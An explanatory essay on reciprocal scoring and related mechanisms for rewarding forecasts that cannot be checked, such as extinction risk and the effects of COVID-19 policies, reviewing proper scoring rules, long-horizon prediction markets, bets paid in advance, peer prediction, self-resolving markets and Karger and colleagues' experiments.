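# Reciprocal scoring: rewarding forecasts of extinction and other questions that cannot be checked

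## Why ordinary scoring fails for extinction and other questions that never resolve

Reciprocal scoring rewards people for forecasts that nobody can check against events. Each forecaster earns more the closer their forecast comes to the median forecast of a separate group. Ezra Karger, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, proposed it with Joshua Monrad, Barbara Mellers and Philip Tetlock in *Reciprocal Scoring* (2021). They had in mind questions such as how many people pandemics will kill over the next century, or how many deaths a policy would prevent. Questions like these, of which human extinction is the extreme case, are unresolvable because nobody will ever observe the answer, or nobody will observe it in time to reward the forecasters.

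Reciprocal scoring is second-best to comparing forecasts directly with the truth when the truth becomes known. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (Lehmann, 2025), which reviews more than 25 methods like reciprocal scoring, makes this clear. This section therefore starts with how forecasters are ordinarily paid and where that approach fails.

### Paying for accuracy

In a forecasting tournament, the organisers ask whether an event will happen by a given date, participants state probabilities, and the organisers score them once the date has passed. The usual measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 70% scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it does not.

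The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, meaning that forecasters expect to do best by reporting the probability they really believe. Write p for the forecaster's true belief and r for the report. The expected penalty is

p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r² = p(1 − p) + (r − p)²

The forecaster's report does not affect p(1 − p). The other term, (r − p)², is zero only when the report equals the belief. A forecaster who believes the probability is 10% has an expected penalty of 0.09 for reporting 10%, and 0.10 for reporting either 0% or 20%. The argument assumes that forecasters care only about their average payment and not about its riskiness.

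A quadratic rule barely penalizes forecasters for rounding a very small probability down to zero, because the expected penalty grows with the square of the gap between belief and report. A forecaster who believes 1% and reports zero loses only 0.0001 on average. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, therefore prefer a logarithmic rule for extreme risks. It scores forecasters by the logarithm of the probability they gave to what happened, so a forecaster who gives zero probability to an event that then happens scores minus infinity.

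Scores of this kind, added up over many questions, also show who is good at forecasting. Superforecasters are people with a record of top accuracy in earlier tournaments, mostly on short-run questions. The term comes from the Good Judgment Project, Tetlock's entry in tournaments funded by IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services. Karger and colleagues describe superforecasters as surprisingly well calibrated on subjects from economic output to elections and pandemics, meaning that events they called 10% likely happened about 10% of the time.

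Organisers do not have to check every forecast. If they check one in ten at random, every expected penalty shrinks to a tenth, but the honest report is still the best one. Lehmann makes this point about studies that have only a small chance of replication. Ordinary scoring fails when a delay makes the reward worthless, or when the chance of checking is exactly zero or depends on the answer.

### Answers that come too late

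A forecaster who estimates in 2026 how likely a pandemic is to kill a tenth of humanity before 2100 may wait 74 years for a score. A prize that distant won't motivate extra research, and the forecaster will never learn whether their methods worked. Organisers can ask about nearer events instead, but Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock point out that it is often debatable whether questions that resolve quickly are relevant to the long-run risk.

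Traders in prediction markets buy contracts that pay $1 if an event happens and nothing otherwise. They can sell at any time, so they can profit before the question resolves. *Save 2050* (2026), a design for a platform for forecasts about the middle of the century, relies on such early sales, but acknowledges that nothing pulls the price towards the truth until the date arrives, and that noise and sentiment may drive it.

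Money held in a contract until it settles can't earn returns elsewhere. Maresca (2026), in *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?*, describes a trader who thinks a contract priced at 50 cents is worth 60. She expects to make 10 cents, a 20% return, whether the market settles tomorrow or in five years. Over five years an ordinary portfolio might return 50% or more, so she doesn't buy the contract and it stays mispriced.

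Long-term prediction markets work worst for events with small probabilities. Suppose a trader thinks an event has a 1% chance of happening within ten years and could earn 4% a year on a bond. If a contract that pays $1 when the event happens costs q dollars, betting against the event takes 1 − q dollars and returns 99 cents on average. The bond would turn the same money into 1.48 × (1 − q) dollars, so the bet beats the bond only when q is above about 33 cents. At 5 or even 20 cents, the trader thinks the price is far too high but doesn't bet against it.

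The size of the distortion in practice is less clear. Maresca reports that Page and Clemen found errors of 4.7 to 10.9 percentage points in a study of more than 500,000 transactions on the exchange Intrade. In Maresca's own simulation, which used AI language models as traders, moving from a four-day to a two-year horizon reduced accuracy by only 0.72 points. Paying interest on open positions, as the exchanges Kalshi and Polymarket now do, removed about 83% of that loss. The problem therefore looks fixable at two years, but language models may trade more rationally than people, and two years is much shorter than 74. For an event with a 1% chance, an error of 0.72 points is also almost three-quarters of the probability being estimated.

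### Policy effects that nobody observes

Some questions never resolve. For example, a government in early 2020 might want to know how many lives a mask mandate would save. It will either impose one or not, and nobody can observe what would have happened under the other choice.

One workaround is to ask for two forecasts, deaths with a mask mandate and deaths without one, then score the forecast whose condition comes true and cancel the other. Karger and colleagues warn against reading the difference between the forecasts as the effect of the mandate, because bad outbreaks also cause mandates. Suppose, for illustration, that a bad outbreak and a mild one are equally likely. The bad one kills 600,000 people without a mandate and 500,000 with one, while the mild one kills 200,000 without and 150,000 with. Governments impose a mandate in 80% of bad outbreaks and 20% of mild ones. A forecaster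 who knows these figures but not which outbreak will occur should expect 0.8 × 500,000 + 0.2 × 150,000 = 430,000 deaths if there is a mandate, and 0.2 × 600,000 + 0.8 × 200,000 = 280,000 if there is not. Both forecasts are honest and correct, but a reader who took the difference as the mandate's effect would conclude that it causes 150,000 deaths, when it actually saves lives in either outbreak.

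Prediction markets have the same problem. In *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023) note that market prices could imply higher mortality with an effective health measure than without it, because the measure becomes politically feasible only when mortality is high. Designs that use such markets to make decisions require the decision-maker to choose partly at random, so that every option has some chance of selection, which would be hard for a government to do in a pandemic.

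Karger and colleagues reword the question to ask what would happen if the government imposed the mandate immediately, with everything else held equal, and compare the answer with a baseline forecast. Forecasters no longer have to think about which outbreaks lead to mandates. However, the organisers can no longer score the difference between the two forecasts, which is what they care about, because nobody will measure the mandate's actual effect.

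### Outcomes that destroy the reward

With extinction, the chance of collecting a reward depends on the answer. Suppose a tournament pays 1 − (r − outcome)² dollars for a reported probability r that humanity dies out by some date. If humanity does die out, nobody collects. If it survives, the outcome is 0 and the payment is 1 − r². A forecaster who believes the risk is p therefore expects

(1 − p)(1 − r²)

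The expected payment is highest at r = 0, whatever p is. A forecaster who believes the risk is 20% expects about 77 cents for reporting 20% and 80 cents for reporting zero. A forecaster who believes the risk is 90% also does best by reporting zero.

Changing the formula does not help, because if survivors receive f(r), the expected payment is (1 − p) × f(r), and the same report maximises it whatever the value of p. Random checking did no harm because it reduced the expected payment by the same proportion in both outcomes, whereas extinction removes the payment in one of them. Lehmann gives the example of a firm that promises to pay an adviser at the end of the quarter for estimating the chance that the firm will go bankrupt before then. The adviser does best to answer zero, because the firm will pay only if it survives.

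On a market, the equivalent is to buy "No" on extinction at any price below a dollar. *Prediction markets have an anthropic bias to deal with*, a post on the forum LessWrong, suggests that this is largely why Polymarket and Kalshi list no such contract. The post also argues that the distortion affects other markets. A trader who ignores worlds with no survivors will value a contract at the event's probability given survival, not its overall probability. If the trader puts extinction before the deadline at 10%, but at 5% if a certain treaty passes, then a contract on the treaty is worth 0.95/0.90, or about 1.06, times the treaty's overall probability.

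The economist Robin Hanson looked for an asset that keeps its value until just before extinction. In *Refuge Markets*, published on Overcoming Bias, he proposed tradable tickets to a stocked and staffed shelter. The ticket price would rise with the danger, but it would also depend on how well people expect the shelter to work and whether they expect anyone to honour the tickets in a disaster.

### Bets paid in advance

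A better-known remedy is to pay one side of the bet before the event. The optimist pays the pessimist $100 now, and the pessimist repays $X later if the world still exists. If p is the probability of extinction, then ignoring interest, the pessimist gains on average when 100 is more than (1 − p)X, or equivalently when p exceeds 1 − 100/X. For a repayment of $125, the threshold is 20%. In principle, offering someone different values of X could reveal the probability they assign to extinction.

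In 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan made such a bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who expects artificial intelligence to destroy humanity. Caplan paid Yudkowsky $100, and Yudkowsky owes him $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI outside human control has not ended the world by 1 January 2030. Under the full terms, given in Caplan's *My End-of-the-World Bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky*, Caplan wins if any biological humans are still "running around on the surface of the Earth". In April 2026 Caplan announced a second bet, with Greg Colbourn, in *Another End-of-the-World Bet*. Caplan pays $250 now, and Colbourn owes him $500, adjusted for inflation, if the world has not ended by the same deadline.

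On the simple formula both bets have a threshold of 50%. But interest cannot be left aside for long. Caplan himself regards the 2017 bet as mainly a bet that real interest rates will stay below 5.5% a year, the rate at which $100 doubles over its 13 years. If the recipient discounts later money at a yearly rate i, then over T years the threshold becomes

1 − (100/X)(1 + i)^T

The threshold for Yudkowsky's bet is 50% at a rate of 0%, about 35% at 2%, about 17% at 4% and zero at 5.5%. An onlooker who does not know the rate therefore learns very little about his belief from the bet. The 2026 bet is more informative because it is shorter. Its threshold is still about 42% at a rate of 4%.

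The method barely works for small probabilities. Testing for a belief that the risk is 1% would require a repayment of $101.01 on $100, and at 4% a year, $100 earns that extra dollar in about three months. Over ten years, misjudging the recipient's rate by a tenth of a percentage point moves the threshold by about one percentage point, which is as large as the risk itself.

The risk of default causes a similar problem. A lender who fears a 1% chance of not being repaid asks for the same premium as one who fears a 1% chance of extinction. People who expect the world to end also have an unusually good reason to spend what they have. Econlib (2012) called the pessimist's trustworthiness the real obstacle and suggested bringing in insurers. Collateral would also reassure the lender, but a pessimist who has to lock up $200 to receive $100 gains no extra money to spend.

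A more basic difficulty is that a loan, like the bet, never has to be repaid if the world ends. A pessimist choosing between the two should therefore take whichever is cheaper, regardless of the probability p they assign to extinction. Caplan argues that people who took their pessimism seriously would borrow massively, and says he has never met one who claimed to. That seems too quick, because someone who puts the risk at 20% still has an 80% chance of facing the debt, and most people would reach their credit limit well before they had borrowed as much as their pessimism would justify.

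Extinction risk is hard to infer from economy-wide interest rates. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) explains that people who expected to die soon would rather spend than save, so rates would have to rise to persuade them to lend. But people who expect to be much richer also save less. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argue that the prospect of transformative AI would raise real rates whether people expected it to go well or badly, so we could not tell from a high rate which they expected. And in the simplest models, an extinction risk of 0.1% a year would add only about a tenth of a percentage point to rates, which is hard to distinguish from other influences on them.

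### Asking without paying

The remaining option is to ask people what they think and pay them a flat fee or nothing. This gives them no reason to lie, but also no reason to put work into their answers. Lehmann argues that if learning more takes any effort or expense and the reward stays the same, the rational choice is not to do it. Estimating extinction risk may take weeks of reading about pathogens or nuclear command systems, and someone who does that reading gets the same reward as someone who writes down the first number that comes to mind.

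This is too bleak a description of actual forecasters, many of whom care about the subject and their reputations. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock count on such motives, though they admit that few people have them strongly enough for the job. Good motives also do little to prevent errors about very small probabilities. They also note that people give too much weight to tiny probabilities when a question draws attention to them and otherwise tend to ignore them. A forecaster who never receives a score cannot find out which mistake they are making. An organiser cannot tell them how their estimate for 2100 compares with the truth, but can tell them within days how it compares with the estimates of other careful people.

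## How reciprocal scoring works and when it rewards honesty

Reciprocal scoring turns that comparison into a payment. Karger and colleagues set it up as follows:

1. The organiser recruits people with strong forecasting records who seem to care about getting the answer right.
2. The organiser splits them into two or more groups that cannot communicate with each other. Members of the same group can share evidence and argue.
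3. Each person submits a forecast of the other group's median forecast.
4. The organiser pays each person more the smaller the squared distance between their forecast and that median.

The reference panel is the group whose median sets the payment. With two groups, each is the reference panel for the other. Using the median keeps a few extreme answers from distorting the payments. If five panel members answer 1%, 2%, 3%, 5% and 40%, their median is 3%, while their mean is 10.2%. If the prize is $100 × (1 − squared distance from the median), someone in the other group who answered 13% would receive $99.

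The organiser can pay as soon as the forecasts are in, so forecasters no longer gain by reporting zero risk of extinction whatever they believe. But they now have a different reason to shade their answers. Write f for a forecaster's report and m for the reference panel's median. Her expected penalty is

E[(f − m)²] = Var(m) + (f − E[m])²

She cannot affect the first term, so her best report is E[m], the median she expects. That equals her own probability only if she expects the other group, on average, to agree with her.

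### Earlier ways of paying for agreement

In 1936 John Maynard Keynes compared the stock market to a newspaper competition in which readers pick the prettiest faces from a set of photographs, and the prize goes to the reader whose picks are closest to the average choice. A sensible entrant ignores her own taste and guesses what the others will pick, knowing that they are doing the same. Peer prediction methods try to get honest answers out of contests like this, where people's reports are compared with each other instead of with the truth.

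The simplest method is output agreement, which pays two people according to how closely their answers match. In the 2004 online ESP game, two players saw the same picture and scored when both typed the same word. The game produced labels for more than 100 million images. Waggoner and Chen (2014), in *Output Agreement Mechanisms and Common Knowledge*, point out that a player who recognises a woodcock may do better to type "bird", because her partner may not know the species. They proved that output agreement has an equilibrium in which both players give the right answer according to their common knowledge. In an equilibrium, no player could expect to earn more by changing only their own report. Common knowledge is what both players know, both know that the other knows, and so on. They also proved that no method that never checks the truth can guarantee more specific answers unless the designer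 makes assumptions about what evidence people have.

*Peer Prediction with More Signals than Reports* (2025) gives a condition under which honesty is an equilibrium for yes-or-no evidence. Whichever kind of evidence a person has, she must think the other person is more likely than not to have the same kind. This condition easily fails for rare dangers. Someone who has seen alarming evidence about a pathogen may still think that most people have not, and she then expects a higher score for answering that there is no danger.

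In Drazen Prelec's Bayesian truth serum, also from 2004, each person gives an answer and predicts how everyone else will answer. An answer scores higher if it is more common than people predicted. People with an unusual opinion tend to take their own view as evidence that others share it, so they expect it to be more common than everyone else predicts and can gain by reporting it. Lehmann notes that the method needs many respondents and a fixed list of possible answers. It is also so hard to explain that experimenters usually just tell participants that they will score higher by answering honestly.

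Proxy scoring applies a proper scoring rule to a stand-in for the truth, such as the average forecast of a crowd. Lehmann classes reciprocal scoring as a variation on proxy scoring, and also calls it output agreement in groups. Both descriptions fit, because the organiser rewards agreement and hopes that the median of a good panel is close enough to the truth to stand in for it.

### Can one diligent forecaster keep the others honest?

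Karger and colleagues illustrate the incentives with a small game. Anna, Bob and Charlie each forecast how many people pandemics will kill over the next century. An answer of 0 takes no effort, 100 million takes a quick search, and 500 million takes serious modelling. If all three give the same number they win a large prize, and otherwise they get nothing. The game has an equilibrium at each of the three numbers. If Anna and Charlie both say 0, for instance, Bob wins the prize only if he says 0 too.

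Now suppose that Anna always does the serious modelling. Bob and Charlie know that somebody in the game does, though they need not know who. Everyone expects all serious modelling to lead to the same number. If the prize is worth the effort, Bob and Charlie have to do the work and say 500 million, because any other answer would differ from Anna's. Karger and colleagues note that the argument would still hold with a million forecasters.

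The result holds because if even one person dissents, nobody gets the prize. In practice, Karger and colleagues recommend scoring against the median, and then one diligent person does not change the outcome. If Anna is diligent but the other ten members of her group answer 0, and everyone in the second group also answers 0, both medians are 0. Anna loses money, which by assumption does not sway her, and everyone else collects the full prize without doing any work.

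Six of the eleven members would have to be diligent to move the median to 500 million. If the other forecasters knew that even one group had such a majority, the lazy equilibrium would disappear. The second group would do best to match the first group's median, and the remaining members of the first group would then do best to match the second group's.

If forecasters were scored against the mean instead of the median, Anna could change everyone's forecasts. Her fixed answer would keep pulling up both groups' means as everyone else tried to match them, until all the forecasts reached 500 million. But a crank who always answered 7 billion could change the forecasts in the same way. Scoring against the median prevents both Anna and the crank from doing this.

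Having every forecaster care a little about the truth is more useful than having one care a lot. Suppose each forecaster believes the answer is 500 million, and puts a quarter of the weight on being right and three-quarters on matching the others. If one forecaster expects the others to say 0, her best answer is 125 million. But the others reason the same way, so she should expect them to say 125 million and raise her own answer to about 219 million. Repeating this reasoning brings everyone's answer closer and closer to 500 million.

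### The formal model

Karger and colleagues build this concern for truth into their formal model. The organiser wants to know θ, the best possible forecast. Each forecaster puts in effort e, at a cost C(e), and receives a piece of evidence θᵢ that is right on average and has variance 1/e. More effort therefore means more precise evidence. She then reports f, and her utility is

U = −α(f − θ)² − π(f − f̄)² − C(e)

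Here f̄ is the average forecast of the others, α is how much she cares about being right, and π is the size of the prize for agreement. The average stands in for the median, which makes little difference when there are many forecasters with symmetric errors. Her best report is

f = (α E[θ] + π E[f̄]) / (α + π)

where both expectations depend on her evidence. It is a weighted average of what she believes and what she expects the others to say.

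Karger and colleagues assume, following Myatt and Wallace's *Endogenous information acquisition in coordination games* (2012), that every value of θ seems equally likely before anyone gathers evidence. A forecaster's best estimate of θ is then her own evidence, θᵢ. If the others report honestly, their average will be close to θ, so θᵢ is also her best guess of that average. Honesty is therefore an equilibrium, however large the prize.

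The prize also encourages effort. An honest report has an expected squared distance of 1/e from both the truth and the average of a very large group, so the forecaster minimises (α + π)/e + C(e). If α is 1, raising π from 0 to 3 makes any improvement in her evidence four times as valuable to her.

### When forecasters share a starting point

Forecasters of extinction have read many of the same books, and they know the best-known published estimates and that humanity has survived so far. If they share a starting estimate μ, and an honest forecaster would put weight w on her own evidence and 1 − w on μ, the same utility function gives a different result.

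Let everyone else put weight k on their own evidence and 1 − k on μ. Their average forecast will be kθ + (1 − k)μ. Our forecaster does not know θ, but her honest estimate of it is wθᵢ + (1 − w)μ. She therefore expects the others' average to be kwθᵢ + (1 − kw)μ. Substituting both expectations into the formula for her best report, the weight on her own evidence comes to (αw + πkw)/(α + π). In equilibrium this must equal k, which gives

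k = αw / (α + π(1 − w))

Suppose w is 0.5 and α is 1, the shared estimate is 100 million deaths, and the forecaster's own evidence points to 500 million. Her honest forecast is 300 million.

| Prize π | Weight on own evidence | Report |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 300 million |
| 1 | 0.33 | 233 million |
| 3 | 0.20 | 180 million |
| 9 | 0.09 | 136 million |

In this example, even diligent, rational forecasters are drawn towards μ. Each forecaster knows that the others have seen μ but not her evidence, so μ is a better guide to what they will report. They reason the same way about her, which strengthens the pull towards μ. If forecasters care only about the prize, α is 0 and they all report μ. This fits Waggoner and Chen's result that rewarding agreement elicits common knowledge.

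Morris and Shin (2002), in *Social Value of Public Information*, derived the same formula in different notation. They concluded that agents who want both to be right about the economy and to match each other overreact to public information and so magnify any error in it. They also showed that someone who averages many reports would want the agents to underreact to it, because private errors tend to cancel out and an error in the public information does not. With twelve forecasters and the numbers above, the organiser would want each of them to put a weight of 12/13, or about 0.92, on their own evidence. Honest forecasters use 0.5, and a prize of 3 lowers this to 0.2. An organiser who knew μ and k could calculate the honest forecasts from the shaded ones, but will rarely know either.

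The effect on effort can also reverse. In this version of the model, the value of slightly better evidence to a forecaster is proportional to (α + π)k². When w is 0.5, this expression equals 0.25 without a prize and 0.16 with a prize of 3, so the prize reduces the return to private research by about a third. When the private evidence is better, with w at 0.9, the same prize more than doubles the return.

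Forecasters also choose what to read. Myatt and Wallace found that people who want to match each other pay attention to the clearest sources, even if those sources are inaccurate. In a tournament on extinction, forecasters would favour a famous headline estimate over an obscure technical report.

The best defence is for forecasters to share evidence within their groups. If twelve members each contribute an independent piece of evidence as good as the one in the example, their combined evidence should get a weight of 12/13. With a prize of 3, the equilibrium weight rises from 0.2 to 0.75, or to about 0.93 in a group of fifty. These figures are optimistic because members who have read the same report do not have independent evidence.

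### Bias, private information, laziness and collusion

Karger and colleagues admit that reciprocal scoring is not "knave-proof", and they discuss four ways in which it could go wrong.

The first is that forecasters may expect others to be biased. Someone who puts a risk at 10%, but thinks the other group is complacent and will say 2%, earns most by saying 2%. Karger and colleagues reply that if the organiser recruits only people with strong records, forecasters no longer gain by betting that the others are biased. *Mantic Monday 11/15*, a 2021 Astral Codex Ten blog post, points out that good forecasters who expect bad forecasts from the other side will predict bad forecasts, so everyone has to be good, know that the others are good, and know that the others know it. Strong records on short-run questions help, but they do not show that someone is unbiased about the next century. A forecaster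 who suspects the others of complacency about extinction will never see a result that proves her wrong. In one of Karger and colleagues' own studies, more than a third of the forecasters who answered a survey said they had sometimes reported something other than their exact beliefs.

A more serious problem is private information, which is evidence that a forecaster has and expects the others to lack. Karger and colleagues imagine someone who finds a relevant article in an uncommon language. If she doubts that the other group will find it, she can expect a better score by ignoring it. To address this, they propose large groups whose members share what they find. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding the article, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%.

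That figure depends heavily on its assumptions. If each person's chance is 1%, the whole group misses the article 61% of the time. If the chance is 10% but the group has only twelve members, it misses the article 28% of the time. The chances are unlikely to be independent, since people recruited from the same forecasting tournaments will often speak the same languages and follow the same news. Even if one person in a group of 50 finds the article, she barely moves the median unless she persuades many of the others. Astral Codex Ten likens the problem to a ban on insider trading, "which is supposed to be good", but such a ban protects other traders, whereas the organiser of a forecasting tournament wants to know what the insiders know.

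To discourage laziness, Karger and colleagues suggest recruiting people who value their reputation among teammates, requiring everyone to contribute visibly to the group's discussion, and holding a competition for the best written rationale, with outside judges. These measures are sensible, but they have little to do with reciprocal scoring, since an organiser could use all of them while paying a flat fee for the forecasts. If they turn out to account for most of the forecasters' effort, the prize for agreement adds little.

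Finally, two friends in different groups could collude by agreeing on a number and skipping the research. Karger and colleagues propose to hide who belongs to which group, monitor how forecasters reason, and use more than two groups or score people against randomly chosen members of other groups. Scoring against the median already limits what two friends can achieve, since one person usually cannot move it far. The greater danger is that members who can see their own group's median while they work could leak it, and whoever receives it could collect nearly the full prize. According to Astral Codex Ten, the safeguards probably would not stop a dedicated cheater, but all tournaments are open to cheating in theory and most work well enough anyway.

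### Very small probabilities

Even if everyone is honest, squared distance, like the Brier score, barely penalizes large relative errors in small probabilities. Suppose the prize is again $100 × (1 − squared distance), and the reference panel's median for some risk is 1%. A forecaster who reports 0.01%, a hundredth of the median, loses about one cent. If the median for another question is 50% and she reports 60%, she loses a dollar.

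The organiser can also fix most of this with a logarithmic rule, which sets the penalty at −[m log f + (1 − m) log(1 − f)], where m is again the panel's median. Compared with matching the median, reporting 0.01% when the median is 1% then adds 0.036 to the penalty, and reporting 60% when it is 50% adds 0.020. The change makes differences between small probabilities matter, but it doesn't make forecasters more honest, because a forecaster's best report is still the median she expects.

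### Self-resolving prediction markets

Srinivasan and colleagues, who include Karger, use this logarithmic rule in a later design that deals with private information more directly. In a self-resolving prediction market, forecasters arrive one at a time, see all the earlier forecasts and add their own. After each forecast, the market has a small fixed chance of closing. When it closes, the last forecast is treated as the truth. Everyone except the last few forecasters earns money according to how much closer they moved the forecast to the last one, and the last few receive a flat fee. If the chance of closing is 1% and the last twenty people get the fee, markets have 100 forecasters on average, and each forecaster has about an 18% chance of getting the fee.

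The forecaster who found the untranslated article no longer has to wonder whether anyone else will find it. Later forecasters see her forecast and can infer that she has evidence for it. If she reports honestly and they believe her, she should expect the final forecast to equal her own on average, because she cannot predict which way later evidence will move the forecast.

But a forecaster might also mislead the people who forecast after her. Srinivasan and colleagues give the example of a forecaster whose evidence could lead her to believe either 49% or 99%, and in fact leads her to 49%. She is scored on how well she matches the next person, who has almost no evidence, and the best possible score is 0. If she reports 49%, she scores −0.693. If she reports 99%, the next person believes her and says about 99% too, and she scores −0.055, because the rule rewards confident agreement more than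 uncertain agreement.

This is why the last few forecasters get a flat fee. Everyone whose pay depends on the final forecast is followed by several other forecasters, whose independent evidence outweighs any attempt to mislead. Srinivasan and colleagues prove that with enough of these later forecasters, honest reporting is an equilibrium. Lazy equilibria still exist, but they are less attractive than under reciprocal scoring. If everyone repeats the same number, nobody after the first forecaster improves on the previous forecast, so those whose pay depends on the final forecast earn nothing from it.

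Srinivasan and colleagues also consider using two separate markets, each scored against the other, which would be closer to reciprocal scoring. This would remove the opportunity to mislead, but forecasters would again have an incentive to shift their reports towards the shared starting estimate. That incentive weakens as the other market gathers more independent evidence. Srinivasan and colleagues prefer a single market, partly because each of the two markets would collect only half of the information.

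Srinivasan and colleagues' proof requires forecasters to be fully rational, to share the same starting beliefs, and to hold evidence that is independent of each other's once the true answer is given. The last condition is doubtful for extinction, because forecasters draw on the same small literature. If they all rely on the same mistaken estimate, adding more forecasters to the market will not correct it. Srinivasan and colleagues do not test the design on real forecasters, and they call such tests the most important next step.

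## What the experiments found

Karger and colleagues tested reciprocal scoring on people in two studies. In the first, they asked about quantities that anyone could look up within weeks, so they could measure accuracy. In the second, they asked about the effects of COVID-19 policies, which nobody can observe.

### Ten questions with known answers

In early June 2021, Karger and colleagues asked users of the survey site Prolific to forecast ten quantities for 30 June, including the price of oil, the temperature in New York, new COVID-19 cases in India and the number of earthquakes worldwide. For each quantity, participants gave five figures that they thought the true value had a 5%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 95% chance of falling below, respectively. The researchers excluded people who rushed, failed comprehension checks or gave impossible answers, leaving 1,284 participants.

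Karger and colleagues paid every participant $5 and divided them at random into three groups, each with five prizes of $100. In the Brier group, the prizes went to the people whose forecasts came closest to what happened. In the reciprocal group, they went to the people who best matched the forecasts of a panel of 17 superforecasters. The control group learned that a lottery would decide the prizes and that accuracy would not affect their pay.

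The main measure of error was the squared distance between a participant's 50% figure and the true value. A second measure used all five figures. To combine questions with different units, Karger and colleagues rescaled the errors so that 0 is the control group's average error and one unit is the standard deviation of that group's errors. Lower scores are better. The control group's median is below 0 because a few very bad forecasts raise its average.

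| Group | People | Median error, 50% figure | Median error, all five figures | Median minutes spent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 433 | −0.34 | −0.32 | 37 |
| Reciprocal | 428 | −0.52 | −0.51 | 44 |
| Brier | 423 | −0.53 | −0.61 | 41 |
| Superforecasters | 17 | −0.87 | −0.82 | 135 |

On the main measure, the reciprocal and Brier groups both clearly beat the control group, and the reciprocal group's improvement was nearly as large as the Brier group's. The difference between the two had a p-value of 0.40, meaning that if the methods were equally good, chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about 40% of the time.

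A p-value of 0.40 does not prove that the methods are equally good, because a study too small to detect a modest difference could easily produce a value that high. The published averages and standard deviations imply a 95% confidence interval for the difference that runs from about 0.07 in favour of reciprocal scoring to 0.19 in favour of Brier scoring. The second figure is slightly larger than the Brier group's whole average advantage over the control group, which was 0.18. To show equivalence, Karger and colleagues would have had to name the largest loss of accuracy they could accept and show that the interval excluded anything worse.

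On the second measure the Brier group did better than the reciprocal group, with a p-value of 0.03. But this measure is flawed because it rewards narrow ranges. It adds up the squared distances between the true value and each of the five figures, so a forecaster can expect to do best by giving the same number five times, however uncertain she is. The Brier group's typical range was narrower than the reciprocal group's on eight of the ten questions and equal on the other two, which may account for some of its lead.

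The comparison with the control group also has a weakness. Participants in both scored groups read that the best way to win was to be accurate or to state their true beliefs, while the control group read that they should answer as they would when talking with friends. Telling people that honesty will be rewarded can have a large effect by itself. Lehmann describes an experiment by Weaver and Prelec in which people said they would give 77% of their earnings to charity when the question was hypothetical, and gave 44% when it was real. Another group, asked hypothetically but told that honest answers would earn them more, said 47%. So the reciprocal group may have beaten the control group partly because they believed accuracy would be rewarded, and another scoring formula with the same instructions might have worked as well.

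### Predicting a panel of superforecasters

In this study, ordinary people predicted superforecasters' forecasts. In true reciprocal scoring, the superforecasters would also have had to predict theirs, so Lehmann argues that the study is closer to a test of proxy scoring. If participants thought the superforecasters knew much better than they did, they had a stronger reason to look for the truth than if they had been predicting people like themselves. Lehmann adds that skilled forecasters may respond differently and may be better at colluding.

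Accounts also differ on how the panel earned its prizes. In the main text, Karger and colleagues write that the superforecasters competed for the best Brier scores, so their forecasts were tied to real events. But participants in the reciprocal group read, in the instructions included in the appendix, that superforecasters would be scored on how well they matched other superforecasters. Lehmann appears to be mistaken in writing that participants heard nothing about the panel's scoring.

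If participants believed the instructions, their situation was a little closer to reciprocal scoring than Lehmann acknowledges, because they were predicting people who supposedly had to predict each other. But the same screen described superforecasters as very accurate. If the main text is right, the panel also had an incentive that no organiser can offer a panel on extinction.

The forecasts suggest that most people in the reciprocal group, who were paid to predict the superforecasters' answers, made ordinary forecasts and hoped that the superforecasters would agree. On seven of the ten questions, the Brier group's median forecast was closer to the superforecasters' median than the reciprocal group's was. For new COVID-19 cases in India, the superforecasters' median was about 75,000, against 118,000 in the Brier group and 122,000 in the reciprocal group.

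Karger and colleagues want forecasters to report their own best estimates, but the questions in this study gave them little reason to do anything else, because few people have a theory about how superforecasters misjudge the price of oil. Many people do have theories about how other forecasters misjudge extinction, and the study cannot show what those people would report.

A direct test of reciprocal scoring would pay two groups of skilled forecasters to predict each other's forecasts on questions with known answers, then compare them with similar forecasters who earn a flat fee or a Brier-based prize. Lehmann's 2025 review includes no such experiment.

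### Two teams and thirteen COVID-19 policies

In their second study, which ran for two weeks in the summer of 2020, Karger and colleagues had two groups predict each other's forecasts. They recruited two teams of a dozen forecasters each, all with strong records, and the final sample included 22 of them. Each person forecast how many Americans would die of COVID-19 in 2020 and 2021, and how many would die if the government immediately imposed each of eleven policies and two policy bundles. Their bonus depended on how close their forecasts came to the other team's median. They worked alone for four days, then shared evidence on message boards.

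The two teams ranked the policies similarly. The rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and about 0 when they are unrelated, was 0.83 for lives saved in 2020 and 0.85 for 2021. The 2021 figure is weaker evidence because the teams forecast only five of the thirteen options for that year.

The forecasters expected a combination of a mask mandate, free masks and a three-week stay-at-home order to save the most lives in 2020, about 48,000. They expected the stay-at-home order alone to save 27,500 and a ban on gatherings of more than ten people to save about 22,000. They expected a $20 billion prize for a vaccine to save no lives that year. For the mask mandate alone, Karger and colleagues give 20,750 in one place and 30,000 in another, probably because they combined the forecasts in different ways. The difference between two medians need not equal the median of the individual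 differences.

On Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander reported that the two teams' forecasts matched, then asked, "But are they correct?" He had looked into the same subject and judged a study by Brauner and colleagues to be the best available. He would not have been impressed if the forecasters had matched its results, because they might have found the study and repeated it. Two teams can also agree with each other because both relied on the same study.

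Agreement between the teams is weak evidence that their estimates are accurate. Each estimate is the truth plus an error that both teams share and an error of the team's own. Subtracting one estimate from the other cancels the truth and the shared error, so the gap reflects only the teams' separate errors. It would be just as small if both teams had relied on the same bad model. The study also paid forecasters for agreeing and had no unpaid pair of teams for comparison, so it can't show how much they would have agreed anyway.

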